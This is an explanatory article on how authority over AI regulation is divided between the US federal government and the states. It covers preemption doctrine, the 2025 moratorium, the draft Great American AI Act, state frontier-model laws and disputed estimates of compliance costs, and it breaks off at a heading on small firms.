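# Dividing Authority over AI between the US Federal Government and the States

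## How power over AI is divided in the United States

The US federal government and the states both make laws about artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general AI statute, so companies that build or use AI are subject to a mix of older federal laws, presidential orders and a growing number of state laws specific to AI. Since 2025, Congress has debated whether a single federal law should override the state laws and, if so, which ones.

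Lawmakers have not settled on a definition of AI. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress defined it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. State and local governments may define it differently. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), advised Congress that it could include a common definition in any federal law. Such a definition is hard to write because it must be broad enough to still apply as the technology changes, but narrow enough for a company to tell whether it has to comply.

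### States, Congress and the Supremacy Clause

States have a general power to govern, which courts call the police power. It covers public health, safety and welfare, and states can use it without a grant of power from the Constitution. A state legislature concerned about chatbots posing as therapists, or about software that screens tenants, can therefore pass a law on the subject.

Congress can legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution. In a note on preemption, the Congressional Research Service (2018) quoted the Supreme Court's reasoning that the list is itself a limit, since there would be little point in naming some powers if Congress held all of them. Under the Tenth Amendment, the states keep whatever legislative power the Constitution does not give to Congress. The listed power that matters most for AI is the power to regulate commerce among the states. It covers much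 of what the companies selling the leading models do, because they sell them nationwide.

When federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to follow it.

To preempt state law, a federal law must meet two requirements that the Supreme Court set out in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). It must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors. The statute in *Murphy* forbade states to authorize sports betting. It gave private actors no rights and put no restrictions on them, but only told state legislatures which laws they could not pass. The Court struck it down, holding that Congress cannot give states such orders, a principle known as the anticommandeering rule. Under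 this rule, Congress may free AI developers from every testing rule except a federal one, which would leave a contrary California rule without effect, but it may not order the California legislature to repeal its rule.

### The terms of the debate

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, which lawyers call express preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would do this, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its central clause would "preempt State regulation specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years after enactment (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

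A federal statute can also preempt state law by implication. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2023), described the two forms that the Supreme Court recognizes. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add rules of their own; the Court has found this for nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. If federal law forbade a certain warning on an AI diagnostic tool and a state required it, the state's requirement would be preempted. A statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. The Court once held that federal car safety rules preempted injury claims that the statute's own preemption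 clause did not cover.

A *federal floor* is a federal minimum that states may exceed. According to Duke University's guide to preemption clauses (2022), a floor usually consists of an express preemption clause with an exception for stricter state requirements. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for a floor of binding national safety standards for advanced AI.

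A *federal ceiling* is a federal rule that states may not make stricter. Suppose Congress gave AI companies ten days to report a serious accident. If the rule were a ceiling, no state could require a report within three days, but any state could if it were a floor.

A *moratorium* bans states from making or enforcing certain laws for a set period. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) examined the best-known example, Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. The section would have stopped state and local governments from regulating AI models and systems for ten years. Unlike a ceiling, it set no federal standard for companies to meet in the meantime. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, and *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that 99 senators voted against it.

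A *savings clause* lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. The one in the draft Great American AI Act covers state laws on what happens after a model's release, including its sale and use, and state laws "of general applicability," which apply to everyone and do not single out AI. Under the draft, a state could still prosecute an AI company for fraud. Other savings clauses are narrower and preserve only remedies, so that an injured person can still sue under state law.

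The draft Great American AI Act also depends on a distinction between *developers*, which build models, and *deployers*, which use them on or for other people. OpenAI is the developer of the GPT models, and a hospital that uses one of them to sort patients' messages is a deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models to the public through ChatGPT. The act would preempt state laws aimed at development but not those aimed at deployment, and much of the argument about preemption concerns how cleanly the two can be separated.

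A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models. Several statutes set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. That number comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, when reportedly no model in use had reached it. By May 2025, one model, xAI's Grok-3, had done so, according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but the models it covers change as developers use more computing power.

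### Federal regulators and their older laws

Most of the laws Congress has passed about AI concern the government's own research and use. The Congressional Research Service found that members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term since 2017 and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a White House office, an interagency committee and an advisory committee. None of these laws gave any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, and none prohibited any use of it.

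Congress has since acted on one narrow harm through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated images. In December 2025, it was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

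Most federal regulation of AI in the private sector therefore comes from agencies that enforce older laws in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, so the maker of a program that looks for tumors in X-rays generally needs the agency's authorization before selling it. The other regulators described here mostly act after a product is in use and someone has complained or an investigator has noticed a problem.

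The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it used that ban against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement barred the chain for five years from using the technology for surveillance. The commission can also pursue a company that makes false claims about what its AI does.

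The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against employment discrimination, which apply whether a manager or a program rejects an applicant. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that the company's hiring software automatically rejected older applicants.

Several agencies share authority over AI in finance. Banking and consumer finance regulators enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to know the reasons. The act has no exception for lenders who rely on a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors, including about AI.

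These powers apply to AI without new legislation, but each agency's statute limits its authority. The FDA has no general power to examine a chatbot for its potential to help someone attack a power grid, and the EEOC has no authority over a model that plays no part in employment. The FDA and the financial regulators work within particular sectors, while the FTC and the EEOC work across most of the economy. All four regulate products and conduct, and no federal statute regulates frontier models as such. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2025 that the federal emphasis appeared to be moving from safety under President Biden to security under President Trump.

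Opinion in Washington has mostly favored keeping this arrangement. A bipartisan House task force endorsed regulation by sector in December 2024. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for AI that rejected a new federal rulemaking body, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The framework also asked Congress to preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*. Some of the bills before Congress in December 2026, however, would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department for advanced models.

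### Presidential orders and state laws

Presidents have governed frontier models by order, and such rules can disappear quickly. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and testing. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the new administration dismissed national security concerns about AI for months, then changed course after the developer Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that by December the administration's approach amounted to approval before release. No statute requires a later president to continue that approach.

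The states have meanwhile legislated on AI far more than Congress has. By late April 2025, at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had considered more than 1,000 bills that year that mentioned AI. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported in *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) that states had already enacted hundreds of AI laws. Most of these laws, such as those that set up study committees or offer guidelines for schools, place no duties on developers or deployers. Far fewer impose such duties, though MultiState found legislatures turning to laws of this kind more with each session. They include California's requirements that developers of generative AI mark its output and disclose what data they trained it on.

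The Trump administration has tried to check state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In response to a December 2025 executive order, the Justice Department formed a task force on January 9, 2026, to challenge these laws in court, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), thought the effort was far from certain to succeed. A state AI law stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress preempts it or the state repeals it.

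### Chronology, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 1, 2025: The Senate struck the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill.
- December 2025: President Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence."
- January 9, 2026: The Justice Department established its AI Litigation Task Force.
- March 20, 2026: The White House published its legislative framework for AI.
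- April 2026: Anthropic announced its Mythos model.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- July 23, 2026: They introduced its frontier oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act, by the account in *Congress moves at tech pace*.
- September 14, 2026: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.
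- December 4, 2026: Hashim and colleagues counted three major frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

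## Why many commentators want both levels to act

Most people who argue about preemption accept that both levels of government will regulate AI in some way. Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, asked a House subcommittee to override state rules on frontier models but would let states punish harmful uses of AI under generally applicable laws. On the other side, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026), written for the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argues that Congress should regulate frontier developers without letting a fight over preemption block the bill. The dispute is mostly about laws that single out AI, especially those that apply to the companies building the models.

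Economists have a rule of thumb that each problem should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own decisions. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) applies this rule to AI. States do well where conditions differ from place to place and local officials know the market, as in housing or insurance. The national government does better where companies sell the same product everywhere, because a state legislature has little reason to consider the harm its rule does to people elsewhere. Frontier models are close to this second case. But much of the argument about AI is over what should happen when the better-placed government does nothing, which the rule of thumb does not settle.

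### Federal capacity

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, set out a five-step argument for a federal role in July 2026:

1. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, government will probably have to intervene in a serious way.
3. That work will almost certainly fall to the federal government. It has far more expertise and money than any state, and nobody else can realistically take charge of complex national security projects.
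4. An agency cannot build the capacity for such work in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building it now.

The first step requires only a real possibility, because preparing costs mostly public money. The argument depends more on the fourth step. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) expect preparation to take years because an agency must recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and obtain legal powers flexible enough for a changing technology.

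Events in June 2026 support them. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock objected that officials seemed surprised, relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process, though he took no position on whether the decision was wise. Conservatives have also raised concerns about federal readiness. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames a lack of staff, mandate and technical capacity for Washington's failure to foresee trends such as AI's rising demand for energy.

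The argument is weakest on whether an agency with the capacity to act would do so. Bullock himself doubted that the Commerce Department would prioritize oversight, since Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown skepticism about AI safety. He argued that a statute would at least give a more willing official the powers to act. Libertarians worry instead that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. In a shorter essay, Bullock (2026) admitted that he could not rule this out, but he thought companies might prefer a competent regulator to an improvised one if the public suddenly demanded action.

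Rulemaking is one example of what federal capacity could add. A legislature can state a duty in general terms and let an agency fill in the details and revise them. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires audits of frontier developers, but it gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," and the developer pays them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, could instead license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on conflicts of interest.

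Federal officials also see classified intelligence, which Thierer gave as a reason to keep states from regulating frontier models. Winter and Bullock said that state governments generally cannot handle detailed confidential reports securely. These concerns do not apply to state laws that require developers to publish safety plans, because developers can do so without disclosing secrets. Winter and Bullock called such laws a decent substitute for a federal law, provided that the states keep their requirements similar.

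Harms that cross state lines give Congress a further reason to act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote that people in all 50 states use AI systems that companies build in a single state, and that people's protection should not depend on where they live. If a model helped someone shut down a regional power grid, the blackout would reach people in states whose legislatures had never considered the risk.

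### Speed, local knowledge and a backstop

States have usually acted first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described them as "regulators of first resort" for new technologies that Congress is slow to regulate. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, according to a New York University count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images without consent. Congress acted on AI-generated intimate images only in May 2025, with the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

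Many of the problems are also local. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the liberal Center for American Progress, gives several examples. One Texas court requires each filing to include a certificate that nobody used AI to fabricate evidence or citations. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set time before elections. New Hampshire and Oregon bar police from using real-time biometric surveillance to identify people in public without a warrant. State officials run these courts and elections and oversee local police, so they are likely to notice problems before a federal agency does.

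Supporters of state action rely most on the claim that states are a backstop when Congress fails to act. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Americans for Responsible Innovation said states had been a "backstop" on technology for two decades. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that preemption would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

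Many Republicans also want both levels to act. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* recounts the opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 260 legislators, from every state, signed a letter against it, and the first named signatory was Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican. Forty state attorneys general also objected, and the Republican Governors Association asked Congress to remove the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a compromise version, turned against it because Congress had not yet passed its own protections for children and privacy. The lopsided Senate vote against the moratorium exaggerates the agreement, however. Alvarez attributed the defeat to poor drafting and the budget procedure, and did not think nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws.

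State law also serves as a backstop when the presidency changes hands. After President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, officials abandoned a proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers that was based on the order. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety plans. These laws require less detail than the federal rule would have, but a new president cannot revoke them.

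States provide an uneven backstop, though. Rubenstein warned that states with more money and technical skill can oversee AI in ways that others cannot. Some state laws also help only people within the state. A Colorado rule on hiring software doesn't protect a job applicant in Wyoming, whereas anyone can read a safety plan that California requires a company to publish.

### What states' experiments can teach

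Supporters of state action often repeat Justice Louis Brandeis's description of states as laboratories, which can try a policy before the nation adopts it. Alvarez pointed to the variety in state AI law. Utah has a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under relaxed rules while officials monitor the results, and Colorado and California have passed broader accountability laws. Rubenstein added that states can run trials at the same time, which gives lawmakers feedback sooner.

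Policymakers can learn from state trials of AI rules if the rules differ between states, the effects stay mostly inside each state, and someone measures them. Rules on the use of AI can meet these conditions. For example, if some states let insurers use AI to set prices and others forbid it, researchers can compare what customers pay.

Rules on frontier models mostly cannot serve as state experiments, because every state is regulating the same few companies. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, explained that training a model takes several months and a company cannot train one version for New York and another for Texas. If the company follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, researchers cannot observe what happens without that rule in any state. Thierer similarly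 argued that a state cannot really try lighter regulation while companies obey California anyway. The states' rules also barely differ; Bullock found the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. Rubenstein, who favors state action, conceded in a footnote that under these conditions the laboratories resemble "a single lab with multiple locations."

States also often lack good ways to review their laws and leave ineffective ones in force, according to a companion essay, The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025). Colorado did change course on its 2024 AI act, which would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. Legislators delayed the act and then replaced it before it took effect. As a result, no one could measure whether it would have reduced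 discrimination, though the episode revealed a good deal about the political difficulties of such a law.

State laws on frontier models have still been useful as pilots. Elon Musk's company xAI complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety plan, and Bullock saw no realistic way for the state to demand a better one. The draft Great American AI Act copies some of SB 53 almost word for word but would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the plans. A failed bill can also be informative. Rubenstein recalled that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google fought SB 1047, an earlier California bill on extreme risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, although they had told Congress they supported government oversight.

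### The case for one national standard

Advocates of a single standard are especially concerned about who makes the rules. California has about one in nine of the country's people, but its rules on model development can shape a product that everyone uses. Thierer counted almost 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York in September 2025, and argued that neither state should dictate policy for the nation. Frazier objected that people in other states cannot vote for California's or New York's lawmakers. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, complained in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that some people seem content to let states effectively set federal policy.

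Some Democrats share this worry with Republicans. Thierer quoted three of them, Governors Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who had all warned that differing state rules could hold back innovation. Polis had even endorsed a moratorium.

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asks for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones," and would forbid states to regulate AI development because it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Senator Cruz of Texas argues that criminal, contract, child safety and consumer protection laws already govern AI, so state laws aimed at it are "needlessly duplicative and punitive." He also warns that only large companies can afford to comply with a patchwork of rules, and that China, which plans to embed AI in 90 percent of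 its economy by 2030, would gain if the United States slowed down.

Knapp replied that fears of a patchwork are largely unfounded, because California, New York and Illinois are converging on what amounts to a national standard. This is a good response to the worry about fifty different rules, but it doesn't address the complaint about who writes them. It partly concedes that complaint, since a few states would in effect be setting the standard for the whole country.

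Whether that complaint justifies federal action depends on what the leading states require. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded from past cases that Congress has reason to override an outlier state when its rule is substantively flawed and could realistically become the national standard. In September 2025 they found no state that met this test. Colorado has since retreated from its AI law. SB 53's approach has spread, but it mostly requires frontier companies to produce documents like those they were already publishing voluntarily, so it is hard to call it an extreme rule forced on other states.

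The duplication argument is weaker than Cruz suggests. Most of the laws he named apply after someone has suffered harm or broken a contract, and they do not require developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents. If existing law were enough, Congress would not need to pass an AI statute either.

The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer, points out that China regulates AI at the national level far more than the United States does, yet has caught up. This is evidence that a country can regulate AI and still compete, but it doesn't show the effect of fifty separate sets of rules, since China's are national. On compliance costs, Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the most contested state laws, such as SB 53, apply to a few very rich companies that can easily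 afford to comply. His argument does not cover broader laws that also apply to small firms.

A uniform federal rule also protects nobody if it requires nothing. The 2025 moratorium would have left states without most of their AI rules and put nothing in their place. The White House framework asks Congress to impose some duties, such as requiring AI services to have features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation among minors. For frontier models, however, it proposes only that national security agencies acquire the technical capacity to understand them and make plans in consultation with developers. It sets no testing or reporting duty for these models, and it would still stop states from adding one. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would require safety plans, incident reports and audits, but Brendan Steinhauser, the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, still opposed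 its preemption clause. ArcaMax quoted him as saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

A single national AI regulator could slow the innovation that some supporters of one standard hope to speed up, and companies would have no state with lighter rules to turn to. Fu and Phillips-Robins noted that critics accuse two national regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, of slowing useful products well beyond what safety requires.

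### Leaving the lead to the states

Some opponents of preemption want states to keep the leading role even if Congress acts. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Steinhauser said that states "should continue to lead on AI protections," and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* defends local power as a way for workers, tenants and poor communities to hold companies to account.

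These commentators' best evidence is Congress's record. The New York reply rejects the comparison between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws because almost no lasting federal AI law exists. Weinberg wrote that Congress had passed no comprehensive technology regulation for a generation. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, believes that Congress should decide on preemption but judged it so gridlocked that "States remain in the driver's seat" (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Alvarez and Rubenstein partly blame the industry, which lobbied against federal rules and then complained about the state laws that filled the gap.

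For frontier models, though, state leadership leaves a large part of the problem unaddressed. States can require companies to disclose what they do, but they cannot supply classified intelligence or run a national security program. Washington can also still intervene when states take the lead. The Fable 5 decision came without any AI statute, and Bullock expects security officials to keep making such decisions case by case for as long as Congress does nothing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argued in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that later risks will be harder to manage ad hoc.

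### Two regulators for the same problem

Some commentators also want federal and state tasks to overlap, although the arguments so far would be compatible with each level keeping to its own. The main reason, given by Rubenstein, is that if one level of government underperforms, another can "pick up the slack," and if one goes too far, another can push back.

One reason to have both levels regulate AI is that each may catch problems the other misses. Suppose a federal and a state regulator each overlook one serious problem in five. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook only one in 25.

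In practice, federal and state regulators' mistakes would not be fully independent. Two regulators who read the same company's safety plan and rely on the same auditor will tend to miss the same things. Overlap helps more when they look at different evidence, as when CAISI tests a model's ability to assist a cyberattack and a state attorney general receives complaints from parents about what the same model told their children. Each regulator may also assume that the other is handling a problem, so when they share a duty, one of them needs to be clearly responsible for acting first.

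Overlapping state and federal rules may require companies to report the same incident twice or satisfy two definitions of a frontier model. Rubenstein accepts this burden because he thinks too little friction can be as dangerous as too much when a technology is changing society. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, is less supportive of friction but takes a similar position on timing. He argues that any important new technology needs some state and some federal regulation, and that nobody can draw the boundary between them before the technology's problems have appeared. He would therefore leave state laws in force until Congress settles on a federal policy, and then preempt only those it replaces.

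## What differing state rules cost

Complying with any AI rule costs a company money, whether Congress or a state wrote it, and complying with differing state rules costs extra. Only this extra cost is a reason to prefer one national standard. Most published estimates also include the cost of regulation itself, and some leave out the extra cost entirely.

### Bills, laws and duties on companies

Most state AI bills fail, and most of those that pass place no specific duties on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Only 28 of the laws, equal to 2.3 percent of the bills, placed specific duties on private developers or deployers. Most of the others restricted deepfakes, bound only public bodies or contained no mandates. Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of bills. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S.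 Chamber of Commerce, warned that state legislators had introduced over 1,100 AI bills in 2025.

The totals also depend on what a tracker includes. MultiState counts bills on study committees and driverless cars, and it counts a New York proposal twice if both chambers introduce it, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) leaves out criminal statutes and fields such as elections and housing. It lists 210 bills that could affect private AI companies, 20 of which had passed by the autumn.

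Legislators introduced more bills in 2026. MultiState had counted 1,561 by March, according to a copy of its tracker kept by Longterm Wiki. But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. At least 20 of the 109 bind private companies, since 14 regulate companion chatbots and at least six restrict health insurers' use of AI. The July count misses California's laws, which the governor could sign until September 30 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

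| Tracker and period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws binding private AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 28 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 210 (narrower definition) | 20 (narrower definition) | up to 20 |
| Brennen, 2025 | no count | 159 | no count |
| MultiState's tracker, to March 2026 | 1,561 | no count | no count |
| Brennen, to July 1, 2026 | no count | 109 | at least 20 |

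No single company has to obey all of these laws. Most of the 2025 laws that bind companies apply to one trade, such as the Nevada law on utility shutoffs and the California law on food delivery apps that MultiState cites. A company that offers a chatbot nationwide has a harder time, because many states have regulated chatbots.

### How overlap changes the cost

A simple formula shows why the number of laws is a poor guide to their cost. Suppose one law costs F to obey, and each further law shares a fraction s of its duties with the first. A company that does the shared work only once then pays, for n laws:

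F(1 + (n − 1)(1 − s))

For illustration, if complying with one law costs $1 million (F), complying with three laws that share 80 percent of their duties costs $1.4 million. Complying with fifty laws costs $10.8 million if they share 80 percent of their duties and $50 million if they share none.

In the example with three laws, the differences between them account for $400,000 of the company's $1.4 million cost. If Congress replaced all three with a federal law as demanding as the first, the company would save the $400,000 and still pay $1 million. A moratorium with no federal standard would save it the full $1.4 million, but only because the company would no longer have any duties.

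AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois impose much the same core duties, so state laws on frontier models are probably closer to three similar laws than to fifty unrelated ones. Illinois also requires audits, which cost extra, but a federal audit requirement would cost money too.

Canadian data give some idea of how much overlap is realistic. *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a common compliance framework for Canada, drew on 15 organizations that dealt with an average of four jurisdictions. Their compliance documents overlapped by 60 to 70 percent. Under the formula, complying with four laws with that much overlap should cost about twice as much as complying with one. Yet organizations that handled each jurisdiction separately spent three to four weeks on each, or 12 to 16 weeks per AI system. The documents had different structures and terminology,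 which probably made them hard to reuse. The sample is small, and ten of the organizations were public bodies, but the results suggest that similar duties save little money if every government requires different documentation.

### Laws that contradict each other

The formula works only if a company can obey every law by spending enough, which is impossible when one state requires what another forbids. Suppose one state required chatbot companies to keep records of every conversation with a minor, and another required them to delete those records immediately. A company could run a different version of its chatbot in each state if it could reliably tell where its users were. Otherwise it would have to leave one of the states. Separate versions would not be an option if the states' rules conflicted over how to train a frontier model.

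Industry groups often warn of such conflicts but have not shown that any exist. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, predicted that companies would have to choose which state to obey and which to leave, but he named no two laws that would force this choice. Crenshaw and Richards also wrote of "conflicting AI laws" without naming a pair. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reviewed dozens of state measures in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) and complained that they are inconsistent, but it identified no two that a company cannot obey together.

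In Engine's review, the closest example of conflicting state laws involves Tennessee and Washington. Engine describes Tennessee's SB 1493 as making it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. Washington requires companion chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. A chatbot trained to comfort such a user might comply with Washington's law but violate Tennessee's. The two laws are probably compatible, because a developer could perhaps obey both by having the chatbot refer the user to a crisis line, and no state requires companies to offer companion chatbots. Even so, the formula would understate the cost of Tennessee's law to a company that had to give up its product.

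### The published estimates

Wagener's estimate is the largest. He calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion would be extra tax revenue. He started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He then assumed the federal government would collect its usual 17.3 percent of the added GDP, and summed that revenue over ten years.

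Penn Wharton's figure is for the whole effect of AI, but Wagener counted all of it as a gain from preemption. This amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws. If a tenth of the gain depended on preemption, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

The other $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener started from a 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumed, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gave a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services.

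He had put the total at up to $269 billion six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Most of the increase came from a different way of projecting AI's effect on growth, and none of it came from new evidence on what state laws cost. CCIA also has an interest in the result because, as CFO Dive noted, it lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. When CCIA (2026) announced a new survey of state laws in December, it repeated that inconsistent rules can raise compliance costs but gave no figure.

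The Chamber of Commerce based its estimate on Colorado's 2024 AI act. According to Crenshaw and Richards, the Common Sense Institute (2025) projected that the law would lead to the loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output in Colorado by 2030. The Chamber used an economic model to estimate the effects of applying the law's requirements nationwide. It found that slower AI investment by small businesses could eliminate 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell by 1 percent, as the institute had projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP.

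The Chamber's figures are little evidence of what differing state rules cost, because it modeled the same rules in every state. A federal law identical to Colorado's act would lead to the same projected losses. Colorado's act also never took effect, so it could not have caused those losses.

A third widely cited number comes from Europe. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology firms, cited a finding that compliance makes up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same estimate to a 2021 study of the EU AI Act but gives it as "up to" 17 percent, so it may be closer to a maximum than an average. The study predates the act's adoption and concerns one law for the whole European Union.

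Privacy law has a longer record. Crenshaw and Richards reported a projection that California's privacy rules on automated decisions would cost businesses over half a billion dollars. Researchers have measured the effects of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent after it took effect. Firms stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data is a small part of those costs. These are costs of strict privacy rules, not of differences between states.

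None of the American estimates puts a value on the harms that state laws prevent. The Common Sense Institute said it mostly left out effects on consumers, which would include any discrimination that Colorado's act prevented. Wagener's calculation gives no value to protections for children online, workers facing automation and people's privacy. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told S&P Global (2025) that preemption would be a blow to laws that provide these protections.

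For frontier models, a small reduction in risk could outweigh the cost of compliance. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* says the Illinois law targets risks that include more than $1 billion in damage from cyberattacks or loss of control. If, again as an illustration, five developers each spent $1.4 million a year on the three state laws, the total would be $7 million. The laws would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.7 percentage points. Nobody has shown that they reduce it by that much, but an estimate that leaves out any reduction in risk cannot show that the laws cost more than they are worth.

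### Small firms

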